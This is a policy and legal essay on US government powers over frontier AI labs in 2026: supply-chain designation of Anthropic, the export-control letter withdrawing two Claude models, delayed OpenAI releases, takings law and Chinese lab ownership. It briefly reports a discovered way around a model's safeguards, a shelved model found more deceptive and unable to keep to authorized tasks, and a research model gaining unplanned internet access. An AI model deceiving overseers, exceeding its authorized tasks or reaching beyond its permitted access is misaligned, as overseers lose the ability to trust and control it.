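The government might have asked for the same Claude without Anthropic's terms of use. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government would argue that the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract changes. Anthropic would answer that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the government is demanding a new product. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Defense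 Production Act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the breadth of the act's allocation power favors the government. That seems right, because Congress expressly let the president set conditions.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals would be much harder to defend, because under the same rules a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some federal agencies think they can compel new products, but he argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this. The government could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts might reject that argument under the "major questions" doctrine, which expects Congress to speak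 clearly before officials claim a vast power.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of those cases. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a general procedural law, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal case. But a judge might be just as reluctant to make a company build something it considers harmful.

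A successful order would let the government use the model, but the government would have to pay for what it ordered, and the order alone would not keep the model from China.

The act is also due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A stopgap spending law then extended it to the current date, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though work under existing ones continues. A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0, would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies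 quite freely, so the new condition might not restrain one who was determined to act.

### Exclusion as a supply chain risk

Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The main statute for this lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military systems when an adversary might sabotage those systems through the supplier's products. The statute is most obviously aimed at suppliers under a hostile government's influence, but Hegseth designated Anthropic because it insisted on contract terms that the Pentagon had originally accepted.

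Hegseth also gave the military six months to stop using Claude, according to Lawfare, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that an enemy might sabotage it. His earlier threat of a Defense Production Act order implied that the country badly needed Claude, which is also hard to reconcile with the designation's premise that it is too dangerous to buy.

Exclusion costs a lab some revenue and may scare off other customers, but the government also loses use of the model. It adds nothing to income or denial. It is useful to officials mainly as a threat, because a lab may accept the Pentagon's terms to avoid it.

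### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Export controls are a stronger way to stop a company because they reach its private customers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone until Commerce relented. Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

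Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

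The letter's legal grounds fit its scope poorly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A risk from Russian military intelligence can justify denying it access, but is a poor reason to cut off a hospital in Canada.

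The more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when Claude answers a foreigner's question. An ordinary export crosses a border, but under the "deemed export" rule, a company also exports when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer in California who shows a Chinese colleague the controlled plans for a chip-making machine has, in law, exported them to China. Whether using a model involves an export therefore depends on whether the user receives the weights, individual answers or simply access.

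Weights are the clearest case, because a lab that sends the file abroad or gives a copy to a foreign employee has handed over the technology itself. But the file stays on the lab's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the lab's staff. The Commerce Department would also have to decide again to impose one. The Biden administration added certain weights to the export control list in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

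Access to a model is a much weaker basis for control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, treated the use of software on a remote server as a service, not an export, provided that the user could not download the code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the bureau also excluded "theoretical or potential access" from its definition of a release in a 2016 rule, because such access reveals no technology. A Claude user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

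Commerce's best reply is that distillation lets a rival get much of what makes Claude valuable through access alone. The essay responds by comparing Claude to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The essay concludes that access to Claude should likewise not count as a release just because a rival could use it for distillation.

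This is a good legal argument, but it covers only foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad has long counted as an export, so a company with users overseas has to rely on the cloud opinions instead. The comparison may also understate the danger, because reconstructing one program's source code is slow, while a lab can use automated accounts to collect millions of answers. That is a reason for Congress to change the rule, but it doesn't show that Commerce already has the power.

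Rozenshtein suggests a way to avoid deciding whether the company has released the model. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. If Claude gives a foreigner instructions for building such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and the company has clearly sent it.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce's letter named the two models but did not identify individual answers or the controlled items they would help to build. The bureau has also said that potential access is not a release, and dangerous answers that Claude has not yet given are only potential access. Rozenshtein himself thinks a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. His theory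 is the most promising for the government, but it supports an order to block certain answers much better than an order to withdraw a model.

Anthropic might have had another defense, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, but it did not wait for a court to decide. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued in federal court on June 23 to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the export question, and it may have nothing left to decide since Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably.

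### What Congress and Commerce have done since

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The Senate sent it to the banking committee, and it was still pending at the end of June. The sponsors of the Senate version said in a 2025 statement from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick that the 2018 export control law does not explicitly address remote access.

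Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Even with the new law, Commerce would have to establish that a model was a controlled item before restricting access to it.

Two later measures concern rented chips rather than models. One is the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

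In November the bureau issued a binding rule on remote computing. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Because the license covers moving the chips or changing their use, the bureau did not have to declare renting them out an export. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes controls on "chips and servers" and does not mention access to models. The June letter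 therefore remains an isolated and legally doubtful precedent.

Export controls mostly serve to deny others the model, though they also give officials a veto over exports, which is part of command. A worldwide order is a damaging way to achieve either, because the lab loses income and allied countries lose access to the model along with China.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. It is the basis for most American sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the president could probably use this law to stop a lab from serving named Russian or Chinese customers, whether or not the service counts as an "export".

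The International Emergency Economic Powers Act fits a worldwide ban less well. Congress barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", and Claude's answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the act, which suggests that judges will be skeptical of other ambitious uses of it.

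No president appears to have used the act against an AI model. It would mainly help a president deny others access to a model, and it gives him no power to take over an American company. He can use it to confiscate property only from foreigners, and only when the United States is at war or under attack.

### Free speech

Several of these powers also raise First Amendment questions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably treat algorithms, but not weights, as protected speech, because people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. They expect courts to uphold a licensing system for releases if it has proper procedures. Classifying AI research, as the United States does with nuclear research, would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

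A company forced to retrain its model might raise a different objection, that the government was making it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic choices about content as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Free speech law would probably protect a lab's research and its model's values more than its right to sell the model to anyone it likes.

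### Seizure and its price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do this without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome". Congress let that power expire in 1953.

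One remaining provision, in a 1948 law on military conscription, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", and nobody has tested it on software. A president who wanted to take over a frontier lab would have a much stronger legal case under a new statute because, as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his influential concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, presidential power is at its height when Congress has authorized the action.

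Even when a statute authorizes the government to take private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation." Courts usually set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Because compensation is based on the owner's loss rather than the property's value to the government, the government would not have to pay extra for the military advantage of owning AGI, except to the extent that private buyers would also pay for it.

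Buying Anthropic would still cost about $1.1 trillion, the value of its outstanding shares at the November 2026 offer price. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, so the purchase would equal about 13 months of the entire defense budget. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $44 billion a year in interest. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a full year's profit would cover less than a quarter of the interest.

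Delay has made a government takeover of Anthropic more expensive. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the company's value at $380 billion in February, when a takeover would have cost less than five months of defense spending. A company that had publicly built AGI could be worth several times its present price. Officials might learn of AGI before investors did and seize the company at the old price, but its owners would surely argue in court that a fully informed buyer would have paid more.

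The government could get some of the gains for much less money by taking a copy of the weights and keeping it secret. The lab could go on selling access, so it would lose far less than the value of the whole company. The government would still need a law or a contract that entitled it to the copy. It can already use patented inventions without permission in return for reasonable compensation, but that right doesn't help it obtain a secret file.

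The government may be able to stop a company's work without paying it anything. In 1942 it closed most gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing because it had neither taken possession of the mines nor used them. A lab could argue that a permanent ban on its only product was different. But a temporary order to withhold one model looks much more like the gold-mine order than like Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

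### Running a lab after taking it

With a statute and a trillion dollars, the government could take a lab's shares, code and weights, but it would not have a working lab if the researchers resigned. It could not make them stay, because the Constitution forbids forced labor and courts do not order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave.

Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could lock out some of the foreign staff needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. Two weeks after the June letter, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Such exceptions would be harder to make for a classified project, because the government generally gives security clearances only to citizens.

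The new owner would also need to rent data centers from Google and Amazon from the first day. The Defense Production Act would be more useful here, because the cloud companies already sell computing. A priority order could put the government's work ahead of other customers' without a dispute over whether the government was demanding a new product.

Officials would also have to make technical decisions with less knowledge than the people they had displaced. In June, the administration acted on a warning from another company, reportedly Amazon, that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described the result as something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, complained that there had been "no hiring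 of experts" for this work, according to PYMNTS. Officials without that expertise can still order a lab to stop, and a mistaken order would mainly mean lost sales, but mistakes about how to train the next model could leave them without one.

### Stopping a lab and making it produce

Export controls are the government's most effective way to stop a frontier lab, though their legal basis is doubtful. Sanctions can cut off particular foreign customers. Supply chain designations bar a lab from some government work but let it sell elsewhere.

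Forcing a lab to produce is much harder. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can clearly require a company to fill its orders for an existing model first, and it can perhaps insist on different terms of use. No statute clearly lets it order a company to build AGI or retrain a model against its will. Seizing a lab would require action by Congress and a vast payment, and its success would depend on employees who could resign the next day.

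The government can partly make up for this by bargaining. A lab that fears losing its foreign customers may agree to give the military early access or a copy of the weights, and the government need not win in court for the threat to work. Baker says the same of the Defense Production Act, whose mere availability can be enough to make a company cooperate. But a lab that gives in still decides how much effort to put into the work, and officials may not know enough to notice if it holds back.

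## Confrontations between Washington and AI companies in 2026

In 2026 Washington tried several of these powers on AI companies. In February it demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude, and punished the company for refusing. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models from the market, then asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. These disputes test whether the government can use a private company's model, keep it from others, and decide what the company does with it, though they have little to do with income.

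These disputes are a small and rather odd sample. One administration started all of them, and it had an unusually bad relationship with its main target. Companies that reach a private understanding with officials don't appear in court records, so the public cases probably make the government look more confrontational than it usually is. None of the models was agreed to be AGI. When one lab refused, the government could buy a similar model from another, which it could not do if only one lab had AGI.

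### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By early 2026 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits.

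For a long time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance as a security problem. Its security agency cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude, officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seems to. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to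 put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts.

Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that such surveillance is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that officials considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects. If they were sincere, Anthropic's terms did not stop the military from doing anything it planned to do. The dispute was over authority, specifically whether a supplier may prohibit some lawful uses of its product.

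The Pentagon had a reasonable argument on that point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought the military faced uncertainty when a vendor it relied on for critical work kept control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation would not want to wonder whether a supplier's lawyers would count the operation as surveillance. The obvious remedy was to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

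Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either shut it out as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

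At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors was the greatest danger to Anthropic. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or around half a percent of its revenue in early 2026. But Amazon and Google, which rent computers to Anthropic, are also defense contractors. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic might have lost the computers it needed to run Claude for any customer. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government-wide ban in late March. By April, contractors had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work but could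 use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk.

### Whether the military lost anything

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. Competition among the labs gave the Pentagon access that its threats had not secured. This works well while several companies have similar models. If Anthropic had been the only company with AGI, competition would not have helped, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act would have mattered much more.

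Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. Claude was supporting operations in Iran when Hegseth designated the company, and his department's order of March 6 allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. In April, a month after that order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Officials also kept negotiating. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that right after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and telling Anthropic "we are very close here". In August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. It seems officials could do without Claude for general purposes but were reluctant to give up a model with unusual hacking abilities. If that is typical, a government would probably find a way around its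 own boycott of a lab with a large enough lead.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case on August 27. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials had argued that Anthropic could access its models once the military was running them. By the time of the ruling, they had largely abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic, and their evidence was mainly the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that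 the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and should have heard the company before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 was still in force. Challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war, according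 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The court held that motive is irrelevant, so Anthropic could qualify as a supply chain risk even with "noble intentions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

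The Pentagon's evidence included an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the case identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let the software keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that Anthropic changes Claude's behavior in every new version, and that the military cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber".

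This part of the ruling is the most relevant to AGI. A government with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the lab decides. But if models improve quickly, the copy will soon be outdated, and the government will need the lab's cooperation to get the next one. To keep using up-to-date models, the government therefore needs some control over what the lab trains, or at least a lab that agrees with it about what to train.

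Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing limits it had announced. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or legally become a national security threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, claiming that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

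Henderson's reading of the statute seems more natural, though the majority's has the advantage that judges need not examine a company's motives. If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon can credibly threaten any lab that wants limits in its contract, but it still could not order the lab to comply. By the September ruling, seven months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic had apparently kept both of its limits.

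### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary arrangement for early access to powerful models. Under it, a lab could give the government up to 30 days with a model before any other trusted partner received it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The lab and the government would then choose the first outside users together.

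Such an arrangement gives the government limited early use of the model. The lab can set conditions on confidentiality and on what officials do with the model, so they might be able to search for flaws in federal software but not use it for whatever they like. The 30-day head start is also modest, between a ninth and a quarter of the roughly four to nine months by which Chinese models have recently trailed American ones.

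Ten days later the administration acted without using any of these mechanisms. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had turned off both models for everyone by late that evening. Anthropic described Fable as a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the government's letter did not specify the danger, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and it said other public models could find them without any workaround. It added that barring the release of any model with such a weakness would stop almost every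 new release in the industry. David Sacks, by contrast, described a near-working cyber weapon.

An outsider cannot easily choose between these accounts. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and according to Anthropic, no tester had found a method that defeated them universally. That somewhat supports the company's account. But a narrow weakness can still be serious if it exposes a dangerous ability, and Anthropic had a large financial interest in calling this one minor.

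Amazon, the reported source of the warning, stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor in Anthropic and perhaps to gain as a competitor, so its motives are inconclusive. The government's dependence on a company for the warning is more revealing, because officials had to judge a technical claim about one lab on the word of another business with an interest in the outcome.

Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26. It ended all the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and both models returned the next day. The reversal after 18 days could mean that Anthropic had fixed a real flaw or that officials had decided the flaw was never very serious.

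The letter clearly showed that the government could make Anthropic comply. The company had defied a cabinet secretary in February and sued in March, but in June it obeyed within hours, though it disagreed just as strongly. It probably did so because willfully breaking export law can lead to prison, whereas in the earlier dispute the Pentagon was threatening to stop being a customer. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but complained that the letter did not follow such a process.

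The letter did less to keep the technology from rivals. It cut off Americans along with everyone else, and it could not retrieve answers that a foreign lab had already collected for training. If Anthropic was right about the other public models, anyone looking for the same flaws could have switched to one of those. Blocking rivals would have required similar orders to several companies, and those orders would not have covered foreign labs with comparable models.

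### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Commerce eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, although it had planned a general launch. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had made it at the government's request. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI accepted the request as the quickest way to a wider release but did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

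The government thus delayed a major product by about 12 days without a public order, two weeks after showing what such an order could do to a company. OpenAI could in theory have refused. The Center for American Progress regards the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other lab. That seems right, although OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington and might have agreed to the delay anyway.

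Reports differ on how much control officials had over early access to new models. RANE wrote that the federal government vetted the first users of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which might just mean it sent a list. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now choosing which organizations got early access to the newest models, which the labs had previously decided themselves. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate if officials object to names on a list and companies choose to remove them.

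In August the White House withheld its finished framework for early access and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records. But in November the government declined to hand over the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

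Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, as he had in the Center for American Progress's analysis. The description fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but a license normally comes with published conditions and a right to appeal a refusal. OpenAI had neither, as far as outsiders can tell. Without them, officials have more freedom in a particular case, but their power is fragile because it depends on companies continuing to believe in the threat.

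### Customers and governments abroad

The June letter was a warning to anyone outside the United States who had built a business on an American model. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has arranged to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. An order based on nationality would cut off nearly all of them, and most can't vote in American elections. American firms with staff abroad, such as Legion LegalTech, were exposed too.

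RANE thought that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors win foreign sales. In May, Garicano and Saa-Requejo had recommended an open model for middle powers, partly as insurance against rationing by the leading labs. Rationing a month later illustrated the risk, although Washington imposed it and the lab opposed it.

The effect on sales is much harder to find. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by more than 140% in the second. The slowdown began just after the shutdown, but Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that summer, and no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter. The totals don't separate foreign customers from American ones, but they do show that customers didn't leave in large numbers overall. Anthropic had warned the D.C. Circuit in March that the Pentagon's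 designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third despite any such losses.

Businesses may react slowly, since replacing a supplier takes time and a sensible customer might first add a second one as insurance. That would barely affect Anthropic's revenue at first, but the next shutdown would disrupt the customer less and might cost Anthropic more money.

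Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to friendly governments such as Britain's, which was among the first to test Mythos Preview and also tested Fable before its release. Britain would lose a few weeks if the framework only gives the US government earlier access. But if it lets the US government decide whether Britain gets access at all, British officials would have good reason to regard an American lab's success as belonging to the United States.

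### What the companies decided alone

Companies made some of the year's biggest decisions about AI models without the government, as far as the public record shows. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

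Amodei announced a longer delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

| Decision | Who made it | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days |
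| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 12 days |
| Pause in training OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No release; a successor followed in November |
| Delay in training Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

The longest of these delays with a stated length was one that a company imposed on itself. Delaying a product doesn't necessarily delay training, since a lab can keep improving a model it isn't selling. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause.

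In September, Trump rejected calls to slow down. Two months later Anthropic, one of the leading American contenders, slowed down anyway. The size of the effect matters less here than who made the decision. If being first is a national interest, a private company decided how much of that interest to give up for safety. The government could have tried to persuade Anthropic to start training sooner, but no law clearly allowed it to require it.

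The government's new powers also apply mainly to models that a lab plans to share outside the company. The 30 days of early access in Trump's June order run up to the date when a lab plans to give a model to other partners. A lab that planned to keep its model to itself would have no such date. It could volunteer the model for testing, but the voluntary arrangement sets no deadline for doing so. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research into more capable AI. Aschenbrenner expects a decisive lead to come from that use, and in 2026 Anthropic could decide for itself how long to wait.

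## How far a Chinese company's success would belong to Beijing

The Chinese Communist Party has more ways to influence a company than the US government has, but it owns less of the leading Chinese labs than one might expect. Dario Amodei did not need Washington's permission to delay Anthropic's next model, whereas the head of a Chinese lab would probably have less freedom. Anthropic's essay on competition with China assumes that the Party would get first access to whatever a Chinese lab built, and many analysts in Washington think the labs already effectively belong to the state.

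### Who owns the Chinese labs

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang Wenfeng founded. It took no outside money until 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in the most, about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, added about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Early reports had said a state chip fund was expected to lead the investment, and Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that the money had come from the Chinese government.

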